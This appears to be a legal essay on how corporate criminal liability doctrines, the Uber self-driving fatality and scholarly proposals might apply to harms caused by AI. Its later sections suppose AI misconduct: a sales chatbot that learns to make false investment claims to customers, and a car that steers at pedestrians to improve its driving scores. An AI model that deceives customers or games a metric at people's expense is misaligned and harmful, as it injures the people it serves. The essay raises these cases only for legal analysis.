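# Corporate criminal liability as a model for punishing AI

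## How courts decide that a company has committed a crime

Corporate criminal liability is the set of rules under which a court can convict a company of a crime, separately from the people who work for it. Most crimes require a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no body to act with and no mind of its own. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the same difficulty with software. An algorithm can manipulate a stock price, but the law requires an act and a culpable mental state, which only people can supply.

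The law treats a company as a legal person, meaning anything that can legally hold duties or rights and be sued or charged. Because a company cannot act or think by itself, the law relies on attribution, which means treating one party's act or state of mind as another's for the purpose of liability. Some offences carry strict liability, so the prosecutor need not prove a guilty state of mind and only the act has to be attributed to the company. Diamantis notes that these offences are the exception in criminal law. For all others, a court also has to decide whose thoughts count as the company's.

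According to Smith (2022), the old common-law rule was that corporations could not commit crimes because they lacked the free will that crime requires, and this rule survived late-nineteenth-century attacks except for public nuisance and some other minor offences. *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2020) quotes a mid-nineteenth-century Missouri court that said a bank could not act from malice because it had "no mind, heart or soul to be put into motion".

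### The American rule: any employee

In 1904 the New York Central railroad's published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the year's shipments. The railroad wanted to keep W. H. Edgar & Son, a Detroit sugar dealer, from moving its sugar by water, so its traffic managers agreed by letter that the dealer would in effect pay 18 cents. The railroad collected the full rate, then refunded five cents per 100 pounds after the sugar refiners' agent submitted a claim. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime, and a jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. Pomeroy was fined a total of $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

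The appeal led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the leading American authority. A clause of the Elkins Act treated anything an officer, agent or employee of a railroad did within the scope of employment as the railroad's act too. New York Central's lawyers argued that the clause was unconstitutional because a fine on the company took money from innocent stockholders who had no chance to be heard. They also argued that it destroyed the presumption of innocence, since one employee's offence settled the company's guilt. Finally, they said that neither the board nor the stockholders had authorised the rebates, and that neither could have done so, because no board has the power to authorise a crime.

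The U.S. Supreme Court treated all this as one claim, that a corporation by its nature cannot commit such a crime, and rejected it. It quoted a treatise by the criminal-law writer Bishop, in which he argued that if a corporation can level mountains and run trains, it can intend to do so, and can act viciously as well as virtuously. But employees level the mountains, so Bishop assumes that their acts can be attributed to the corporation, which is what he needed to defend.

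The U.S. Supreme Court had two better grounds for attributing employees' crimes to their companies. First, civil law already made companies pay for wrongs that employees committed on the job, even against express orders, so criminal attribution extended a familiar principle. Second, the Court reasoned from public policy. Corporations conducted most interstate commerce, and the Court rejected an exemption based on the old doctrine that they could not commit crimes. Otherwise, it said in a passage that Diamantis quotes, "many offenses might go unpunished". The Court still accepted that there are some crimes that corporations cannot commit.

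The case was fairly narrow on its facts, because Congress had written the attribution clause and the guilty employees were managers with real power to set rates. Later courts applied the principle to statutes with no such clause and to employees of any rank. The resulting rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes a company liable for a crime that an employee or agent commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

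The first condition, that the employee acted within the scope of the job, is easy to meet. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction even though the purchasing agent at fault had disobeyed instructions. The second condition, that the employee meant to benefit the company, sometimes prevents a conviction. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), another appeals court threw out convictions because the employees had been serving an outsider's interests rather than their employer's.

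Many scholars think the rule is far too broad. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that the 1909 decision was a serious mistake because holding one party guilty of another's crime contradicts the values behind Anglo-American criminal law. According to Diamantis, critics usually object that the rule makes a company liable for crimes by low-level clerks and by rogue employees who are working against it.

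Diamantis argues that companies control what their employees do, profit from it, and are in the best position to discipline and correct them. A company that may be punished for any employee's crime has an incentive to supervise every employee. That seems right, but if good supervision is no defence, the company also has an incentive not to investigate its own staff, because it may be collecting the evidence that will convict it.

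Diamantis does not defend the whole rule either. *The Body Corporate* points out that courts use the same test to decide both what a company did, such as paying a bribe, and its mental state, such as whether it had a corrupt motive. Diamantis agrees with the critics that the rule is too broad for judging a company's mental state, but thinks it is too narrow for judging its acts, because it covers only what individual employees do and misses harm that comes from their combined conduct or from the company's systems.

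### The English rule: the directing mind

English courts asked which people were senior enough for their actions and intentions to count as the company's own. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a prosecution over the price of washing powder.

On 26 September 1969 a pensioner named Coane went into a Tesco shop in Northwich, where a poster advertised Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d. The reduced packs had run out. The evening before, a shop assistant had refilled the shelf with packs at the normal price of 3s. 11d. without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement had not checked the shelf, though his record book entry for that morning read "All special offers O.K." Coane paid the full price and complained to an inspector, and the magistrates fined Tesco £25 and costs.

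The offence, giving a misleading indication of price, was one of strict liability, so Tesco's state of mind mattered only because of a statutory defence. A trader could escape conviction by proving that the offence was due to the act or default of "another person", and that the trader had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Tesco blamed its manager, Clement. The magistrates accepted that Tesco had a proper system but thought that its manager could not be "another person". The first appeal court held that he could be, but upheld the conviction because it counted the carelessness of anyone in a supervisory job as Tesco's own. The Lords therefore had to decide whether a manager's lack of diligence counted as the company's.

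They held that it was not, and allowed Tesco's appeal. Courts still cite Lord Reid's reasoning. A company can act only through people, and some of them act as the company rather than for it, so their guilty mind is the company's. Lord Reid adopted an earlier judge's comparison of a company to a human body, with a brain that directs and hands that do the work. The brain is the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has handed part of its functions with full discretion to act independently. Under this rule, known as the identification doctrine, only the people who are the company's "directing mind and will" supply its state of mind.

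Clement ran a shop with some 60 staff, but he reported to the board through a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director. In Lord Reid's view, people who carry out orders from above do not count as the company, even when the orders leave them some discretion.

The decision is hard to fault in a case about washing powder. Tesco had sent Clement on a course about this statute, and an inspector visited the shop every week. Lord Reid thought Parliament had created the defence to separate blameworthy employers from blameless ones, and Tesco looked blameless. But the test is not confined to small slips or to this defence. Lord Reid said expressly that the nature of the charge makes no difference. If an employee is not identifiable with the company, no act of that employee is the company's own, however serious. A company therefore usually cannot be convicted of a crime that requires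 mens rea unless someone near the top is personally guilty.

This favours large firms. The person who neglects the shelves may well be a director in a company with one shop, but in a company with several hundred, the people close enough to the work to commit the offence are usually several levels below the board. The prosecutor's counsel warned the House of Lords that the standard of care would end up lower in Oxford Street than at the village shop. Hansard (1971), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that less than six weeks after the decision, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large concern to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister saw no significant loss of protection and proposed to do nothing.

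About fifty years later, Parliament passed the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made a company guilty when a "senior manager" commits an economic crime such as fraud. The law firm HSF Kramer dates this change to 26 December 2023. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then removed the restriction to economic crime. Since 29 June 2026, a company or partnership has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

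Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their job title. According to the law firm Withers, the definition is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities is run, or who actually manage those activities. According to Howard Kennedy's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the change removes many of the practical protections that large, decentralised organisations used to have.

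That is probably true of a regional director. It is probably not true of Clement, since one shop among several hundred is hard to describe as a substantial part of Tesco's activities. The new rule reaches further down the ladder, but the prosecutor still has to find one sufficiently senior person who committed the whole offence. (Failure-to-prevent offences, which penalise a company for inadequate precautions when someone associated with it offends, and Australia's rule on corporate culture avoid that search.)

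### Collective knowledge: adding up what employees knew

Large organisations divide work, so a company's staff may know everything between them even though no one person knows enough to be guilty. An American court faced this possibility in a case about cash withdrawals.

Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within fifteen days. James McDonough, a regular customer at a branch of the Bank of New England, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash thirty-one times between May 1983 and July 1984. He did this by handing a single teller two to four checks at a time, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a felony only if the bank did so wilfully and as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

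The jury acquitted McDonough and the two former head tellers accused of helping to conceal the withdrawals, but it convicted the bank on thirty-one counts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld all the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

The case is famous for an instruction to the jury. The trial judge first gave the ordinary rule that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew in the course of the job. The judge then told the jurors to look at the bank as an institution, whose knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

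The bank objected that a jury could now convict it for having a poor communications network, which is negligence rather than knowledge. The First Circuit answered that corporations divide knowledge and duties into small components, and that the sum of these components is what the corporation knows about an operation. In the court's view, a company should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had combined the information. The court thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for an organisation with this structure.

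To convict the bank, the jury had to find wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the judge gave it separate directions on wilfulness. The government could prove this by showing either that some employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". In judging indifference, the jury was to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check their compliance and respond to warnings.

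There was plenty of evidence for both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A May 1983 memo had told all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookie.

The case can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, a court may add up what everyone in a company knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge, even if no one was at fault for the information staying separate. On the narrow reading, a court may do this only if the company was at fault, because it kept the information separate or did not care whether anyone put it together, and so cannot rely on the resulting ignorance.

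The jury instruction on knowledge supports the broad reading, but the facts fit the narrow one much better. The government hardly needed to combine what different employees knew, since witnesses testified that individual employees knew the withdrawals were reportable. The difference between the readings matters most for crimes that require knowledge but not wilfulness, because the broad reading would convict a company whose only fault was disorganisation. This was the bank's objection.

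Courts have made little use of the broad reading. Several of the precedents that the First Circuit relied on were cases against trucking companies under federal regulations, quite different from fraud or homicide cases. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let pooled knowledge prove that a company had knowingly defrauded the government under the False Claims Act, a civil statute. The identification doctrine also seems to rule out pooling, because Lord Reid's test is whether a particular person was the company.

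Under every one of these rules, the mind that a court attributes to the company belongs to one or more human beings.

| Rule | Whose mind counts | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (US) | Any employee or agent | That person committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit |
| Identification doctrine (England) | The board, top officers and anyone holding their full delegated authority | One such person had the guilty state of mind while acting as the company |
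| Senior-manager rule (UK, all offences since June 2026) | Anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation | That manager committed the offence within actual or apparent authority |
| Collective knowledge (some US courts) | All employees together | What employees separately knew through their jobs adds up to the knowledge the crime requires; wilfulness, if the crime requires it, needs separate proof |

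## Charging a company for what its AI did

When software takes over an employee's job, there may be no person whose state of mind a court can attribute to the company. Prosecutors in Arizona faced a version of this problem after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own sensors and driving software, and the software was in control at the time. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

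The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane |
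| 2.6 | The software reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicted a bicycle directly in the car's path and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

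The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also given it no way to predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software paused for that second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

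Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and records showed her phone was streaming video throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The investigators also found safety failings at Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. The self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Managers seldom looked at footage of the operators unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure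 to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against operators' complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an "inadequate safety culture".

A prosecutor cleared Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons.

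The case then went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

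### Where the attribution rules stop

Polk gave no reasons, so nobody outside Polk's office can say which obstacle kept Uber from being charged. One possible charge was reckless driving, which Arizona defines as driving "in reckless disregard for the safety of persons". Diamantis thinks Uber arguably committed this misdemeanour.

Respondeat superior can make Uber liable only through an employee, most obviously Vasquez. Uber had banned phones, but disobeying instructions does not take an employee outside the scope of the job. A court would have to find that she was driving, and that she was doing so at least partly for Uber's benefit. Neither finding would be absurd, since she was supervising the car for Uber, even if she did it badly. Endangerment in Arizona is a crime of recklessness, so by 2023 there was a guilty employee with a suitable state of mind. For most felonies, however, Arizona's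 corporate crime statute is narrower than the federal rule, because it requires that directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it.

Even if this worked, it would convict Uber of Vasquez's inattention and leave the braking design out of the case. It would also fail if the driver's seat had been empty, as it is in the driverless taxis now carrying passengers in several American cities. The prosecutor would then need to find an engineer or manager who had consciously ignored a serious risk. Whoever approved the one-second delay had a reason for it and was counting on a human backup. That may have been a bad decision, but it falls short of recklessness.

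The identification doctrine makes it harder to find a reckless person whose fault counts as the company's, because that person must be near the top. The UK's newer senior-manager rule might cover the head of operations, but only if that one person had committed the whole offence. Uber's failures look like several decisions, perhaps by different people, each tolerable if the other safeguards held.

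The collective knowledge doctrine, which combines what different employees knew, comes closest to supporting a charge against Uber. Uber's engineers knew that the software delayed hard braking and did not account for jaywalkers. Its trainers knew that people jaywalk, because they trained operators with motorised dummies. Its managers knew that operators used phones at work, having caught eighteen of them between April 2017 and February 2018, and that each car now had only one operator. If their knowledge is combined, Uber knew that it was sending out cars that might not brake for someone crossing the road, each supervised by one person who might not be watching.

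That would be strong evidence on the broad reading of the Bank of New England case. But few courts accept that reading, and knowing the facts separately is not the same as consciously disregarding the risk they show together. The combined knowledge also includes only what people knew, and no human at Uber knew, 5.6 seconds before the crash, that the radar had detected something.

Herzberg's death involved plenty of human conduct to examine, so it is not a clear example of harm without human fault. The rules for charging a company are awkward to apply to that conduct. They would provide no basis for a charge if careful people had built and tested the software and it had still done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

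### Diamantis's three proposals

In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, Diamantis gives three examples of software making decisions for a company. A lender's system approves mortgages in a racially discriminatory pattern, a financial firm's program trades on inside information, and competing retailers' pricing programs arrive at the same inflated prices. If an employee had designed the software to break the law, respondeat superior would be enough to hold the company liable. Diamantis expects that there will usually be no such employee. Some designers will have been careless, but many of the most important offences require purpose or knowledge. Software that learns on its own can also cause harm even when everyone involved is innocent.

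Diamantis adds that this gap rewards companies for automating too early, since untested software exposes them to less liability than human staff would. That is plausible for criminal law but less convincing for liability as a whole, because victims can still sue. Uber, for example, settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

The first proposal deals with the company's state of mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) applies to companies a philosophical theory that a person's mind includes outside aids, such as a calculator or a card index, if they do enough of the person's thinking. A company's mind could then include its servers and automated systems. A court would consider whether the same pattern of behaviour would show knowledge or intent in a company that used employees for the work. If so, it would show the same in the automated company. The proposal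 builds on *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016), which suggests that juries should look at a company as a whole and infer its mental state from its acts and circumstances, as they do with people.

The test suits insider trading well. Suppose a bank's human traders repeatedly bought shares soon after confidential news about those shares reached the bank's files. A jury could infer that the bank knew the news, and under this proposal it could infer the same if a program had placed the orders.

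Treating the AI like an employee gives a less certain answer for Uber, and might well end in an acquittal. A human driver who saw a person in the road for over four seconds and did not slow down would look reckless. A driver who mistook that person for a vehicle in the next lane would look careless at most, and the software's logs resemble that kind of mistake. One crash is also weak evidence of a pattern, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

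The second proposal deals with acts. *Algorithms Acting Badly* addresses when something an algorithm does counts as something the company does, a question the 2020 article left open. Diamantis considers applying control and benefit, the usual grounds for attributing employees' acts to a company, to algorithms. He finds each test too broad on its own and requires both.

The test requires both control and benefit because either alone could make the wrong company liable. A test of control alone might make a cloud provider liable for a customer's trading software, since the provider can shut down any program on its servers. A test of benefit alone might make a shop liable for a search engine's rankings, which it may profit from but cannot control. Uber clearly meets both conditions. It wrote the software, chose the route, could stop the tests (and did, the next day), and ran them to get data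 for its own product. Diamantis describes Uber as the "overlooked person in control of the car".

The third proposal turns this into a rule that courts could apply with little new law. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) defines an employed algorithm as one over which a company has substantial control and from which it gets substantial benefits. If such an algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had caused it, so prosecutors could use the existing rules for employees.

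### Who employs the algorithm, and whose mind is it?

Uber built and ran its own system, but most companies that use AI now do neither. One firm trains a model, and another writes the instructions, connects the model to its customer records or payment system, and decides what work to give it. Both make money from the model. The developer can usually change or withdraw it, while the deploying firm can usually stop using it but often cannot see why it behaved as it did.

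Under the labour model, both firms might be employers, much as an agency and its client can both employ a temporary worker. That seems reasonable when each could have prevented the harm. The risk is that each firm will argue, with some justification, that the other had substantial control. The answer is clearer when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer then has little control left and the firm running the model is the natural employer.

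A French investigation covers both the company that builds an AI model and the platform that carries it. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the inquiry began with alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data at X. Prosecutors later widened it to include suspected complicity in distributing child pornography and sexual deepfakes created by Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds and X carries. In May 2026 the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place X Corp, xAI and the holding company X.AI Holdings under formal investigation, along with Elon Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino. Musk did not appear for questioning in April and had earlier called the inquiry "politically motivated".

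This is an investigation, and no court has found that anyone committed a crime. The investigation does not depend on treating Grok as an employee, because French law makes a company liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. An accomplice must also have helped knowingly, so the prosecutors will probably have to show what people at these companies knew about Grok's output and what they did about it.

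The other difficulty with the labour model is mens rea. If the employee is an algorithm, there is an act to attribute to the company but no state of mind. This does not matter for strict liability, and it matters little for negligence, because a court can compare what happened with what a careful company would have done. For crimes that require knowledge or intent, the labour model must be combined with the 2020 proposal, so that a court can infer the missing mental state from the pattern of conduct.

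Inferring intent from conduct is less reliable for software than for people. Jurors know from experience what people who behave in a certain way usually intend, but they have no such experience with trading programs. Diamantis also does not claim that the programs have minds.

Diamantis replies that companies exist only as the law defines them, so there is no hidden fact about what a company really thought and lawmakers are free to choose a sensible definition. This is a good answer to the complaint that the inference is false, but a weaker one to the complaint that it is unfair, because stockholders and staff would be punished for an intention that no human had. New York Central's stockholders were at least punished for something that a traffic manager had meant to do.

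### Using the AI as evidence

Two other proposals try to make fuller use of the existing rules. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would use the way an AI operates as evidence about the people behind it. It treats the system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram then traces the causal links among developers, deployers, users and AI systems, so that a court can divide responsibility among them.

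In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several other AIs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the AIs, and the user asked only for something lawful. Mukherjee and Chang worry that the AIs' autonomy then protects every human in the chain from liability, or else that blame falls on whoever was closest, and they cite the Uber case as an example of the second outcome.

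This method fits the Uber case fairly well. The discarded tracking history, the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo brakes all came from decisions by Uber's staff about how much risk to leave to the operator. A prosecutor could ask who made each decision and what that person had been told.

Safeguards are better evidence of human intent than goals, though, because somebody chose to install them or leave them out. A system that learns may pursue a goal that no developer chose, and treating that goal as a sign of human intent would then convict people of something they never wanted. The method also finds human fault only where it exists. The method's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, and a criminal court would demand stronger proof.

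Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, starts from the same philosophical theory as Diamantis and tries to measure what a company knows. The idea is that a company knows a fact to the extent that it can find the fact quickly and reliably. For each way of looking something up, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

Here T measures the resources the search is expected to use, such as time, and τ is a reference time suited to the context. The total error rate, ε, combines the chances that the system retrieves the wrong material, that an AI misstates it, and that the check on the answer fails. If these errors are independent, ε equals one minus the product of the three success rates. The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its available methods, and it counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold.

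Suppose the three error rates are 5%, 10% and 5%. The chance of a sound answer is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If the search takes one minute and the reference time is an hour, the score is about 0.80. If the search takes three hours, the score falls to about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.7, the company counts as knowing the fact only in the first case.

Perrier argues that a board which could have found something out in milliseconds has a poorer excuse for ignorance than one that would have needed months in the archives. For example, a modest programme of checks on Uber's camera footage would have shown how often operators looked away from the road. But being able to find something out is closer to "should have known" than to "knew", and criminal law often punishes the two very differently. The threshold also varies with the stakes and the legal standard, and whoever sets it may in effect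 decide the case.

### Rules that look at the organisation

Australia's federal Criminal Code establishes corporate fault more directly. Under Part 2.5, a court attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this through the board, a senior manager or the company's culture, which the code defines as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company or the relevant part of it. It is enough that the culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

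The NTSB's findings resemble the argument a prosecutor would make in such a case. Uber could answer that it banned phones and dismissed nine of the eighteen operators it caught. The prosecutor could reply that a ban means little if managers rarely check. For negligence, the code also lets a court judge the company's conduct as a whole, even if no individual was negligent.

Part 2.5 covers federal offences, but Australian states deal with most road deaths. It has produced few decided cases. It also requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the physical part of the crime. A company's culture can replace the missing guilty mind, but if software performed the act, a court also needs something like Diamantis's second proposal.

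English law has an offence that better fits a death like Herzberg's. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor does not have to show that any one person was guilty, and it makes no difference whether a human or a program was steering. A jury would decide whether Uber's failures were bad enough to count as gross.

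The UK's failure-to-prevent offences also require no guilty mind in the company. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits a crime if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business or an advantage for it, unless the organisation had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, a similar offence has applied to large organisations when an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf.

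Suppose a company's sales chatbot learns that false claims about an investment bring in more money, and makes them to thousands of customers. The chatbot is very unlikely to be an associated person, even though it performs services for the company in the everyday sense. In English statutes, "person" includes human beings, companies and other bodies of persons, but not software. The associated person must also have committed the underlying offence, and fraud requires dishonesty.

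The company can still be liable if a human takes part. A sales manager who notices the chatbot's false claims and keeps it running because revenue is up may well be committing fraud, and the manager is an associated person. An outside firm that runs the chatbot for the company can also be an associated person, but the prosecutor must then prove that the firm committed fraud, which requires finding a guilty person at the firm.

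Parliament could close the gap by making companies criminally liable for any output of their software that would be fraud if a person had produced it. It would then have to either define dishonesty for a program that has no beliefs about whether its claims are true, or drop the dishonesty requirement and convict companies for failing to prevent false statements.

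## Charging the AI itself

When an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the people who built it were careful, the AI may be the only possible defendant. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) makes the best-known argument for charging it.

### Hallevy's three models

Under two of Hallevy's three models, a human is guilty of the AI's crime. The perpetration-via-another model treats the AI as an innocent instrument. Someone who programs an AI to steal is guilty of the theft, just as an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery. The natural-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who should have foreseen their AI's crime but did not intend it. The AI itself is guilty only under the direct liability model, and only if it meets every element of the offence, including the mental one.

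Hallevy defends direct liability by comparing AI to companies, and sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting one and convicting the other. But courts convict companies by attributing to them the state of mind of someone who works there. When no human has a guilty state of mind to attribute to the AI, the comparison helps only if the AI has one of its own or the law can construct one for it.

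Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, object to the name of Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model. In criminal law the phrase normally applies to accomplices. Someone who helps a thief commit a theft is also guilty of a murder the thief commits along the way, if the murder was reasonably foreseeable. A careless programmer has not helped anyone commit a crime, so the programmer's fault is ordinary negligence. The label matters because an accomplice can be convicted of the full offence, while a careless person usually faces a lesser one. Abbott and Sarch accept that Hallevy distinguishes the two situations, and they think existing law can handle both.

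### Hard AI Crime

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that was part of an art project and had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery displayed. The authorities eventually returned the program and all its purchases except the Ecstasy.

Abbott and Sarch adapt this story into a harder case, the "Harvard Automated Shopper", in which an AI buys class materials for new Harvard students. After training on students' online discussions of engineering projects, it learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web and ships it to student housing, where students die. The programmers had lawful aims, and the programmers, the buyers and Harvard all took reasonable care.

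A Hard AI Crime is conduct by an AI that would be criminal in a person and that the law cannot feasibly or properly trace to a culpable human. Tracing may be impractical because thousands of people contributed to the software, or because they did so long ago. It may also be bad policy if several people's mistakes combined to cause a disaster but each was too small to be worth criminalising. Abbott and Sarch largely set aside cases in which a guilty person exists but the police cannot find them, because that problem also arises without AI. They expect almost all AI crimes to be traceable to someone.

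The usual ways of holding a person criminally liable fail in the Harvard case. Innocent agency, the doctrine behind the example of the five-year-old, requires someone who intended the AI to cause the prohibited result or knew that it would. Criminal negligence requires a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Constructive liability holds someone who commits a lesser crime responsible for a more serious one, even if the further harm was unforeseeable. For example, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. The doctrine could also cover hackers who use an AI to drain a fund and accidentally shut down an electrical grid, but it does not apply to the Harvard programmers because they committed no lesser crime.

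Lawmakers could make it a crime to develop any system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Abbott and Sarch reject this because every technology carries some risk, and most of the internet's early developers would probably have been guilty.

The example works only on the assumption that nobody could have foreseen the purchase. A real jury might wonder why a program for buying textbooks could reach the dark web, and why nobody reviewed unusual orders. Each such incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so some conduct that starts out as Hard AI Crime will become ordinary negligence.

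### Could an AI be guilty?

Abbott and Sarch would punish an AI only if doing so brought enough benefit, respected the limits that desert and capacity place on punishment, and worked better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. They think punishment could push developers and owners to build safer systems, and that public condemnation could vindicate victims. They are wary of the second benefit because a popular punishment may still be unjust.

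The limit of desert forbids punishing anyone more than they deserve. Abbott and Sarch think this limit does not protect AI, which they believe is not conscious and has no interests or well-being to harm. Capacity is a more serious obstacle to punishing AI. Criminal law punishes only those who can weigh reasons for and against acting, which is why infancy and insanity are defences. Software also seems to have no mens rea. Abbott and Sarch offer three answers.

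One approach is to attribute the mental states of an AI's developers, owners or users to the AI. This reverses the usual direction of respondeat superior, in which the employer answers for the employee, by making the product take on its maker's guilt. It does not help with Hard AI Crime, where no maker is guilty. When a maker is guilty, the approach is unnecessary because the prosecutor can charge that person.

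Another option is to create strict-liability offences that only an AI can commit. The standard objection to strict liability is that it brands innocent people as wrongdoers, which is a much weaker objection if the defendant is software. But even strict liability requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. On one common account, a voluntary act is a bodily movement guided by a conscious mental representation, and it is hard to see how software could perform one. A legislature could drop this requirement for AI, or it could impose a legal duty on AI to avoid certain harms, so that an AI that caused one would be guilty by omission. This would work in theory, but Abbott and Sarch concede that convicting defendants without fault may dilute the condemnation that was supposed to justify punishing AI.

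Their most ambitious answer is to define guilt by how a system behaves. On the theory they adopt, criminal law blames people for conduct that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company shows too little regard if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI might do so if its developers had programmed it to take account of human interests and legal requirements, and it then acted in a way inconsistent with giving them proper weight.

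They borrow their account of intent from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian looks for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusts course when the pedestrian moves. A driver who merely foresees a collision does neither. A court could ask whether a self-driving car was monitoring its surroundings for ways to make the collision more likely, and whether it was disposed to adjust its behaviour to do so. If so, the car had the purpose of hitting the pedestrian, either as a goal in itself or as a means to another.

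Suppose the car steers at pedestrians only to reduce shadows on the road, because fewer shadows improve its driving scores. Abbott and Sarch suspect that this still counts as intent, just as killing a relative for an inheritance is murder even if the killer only wants the money.

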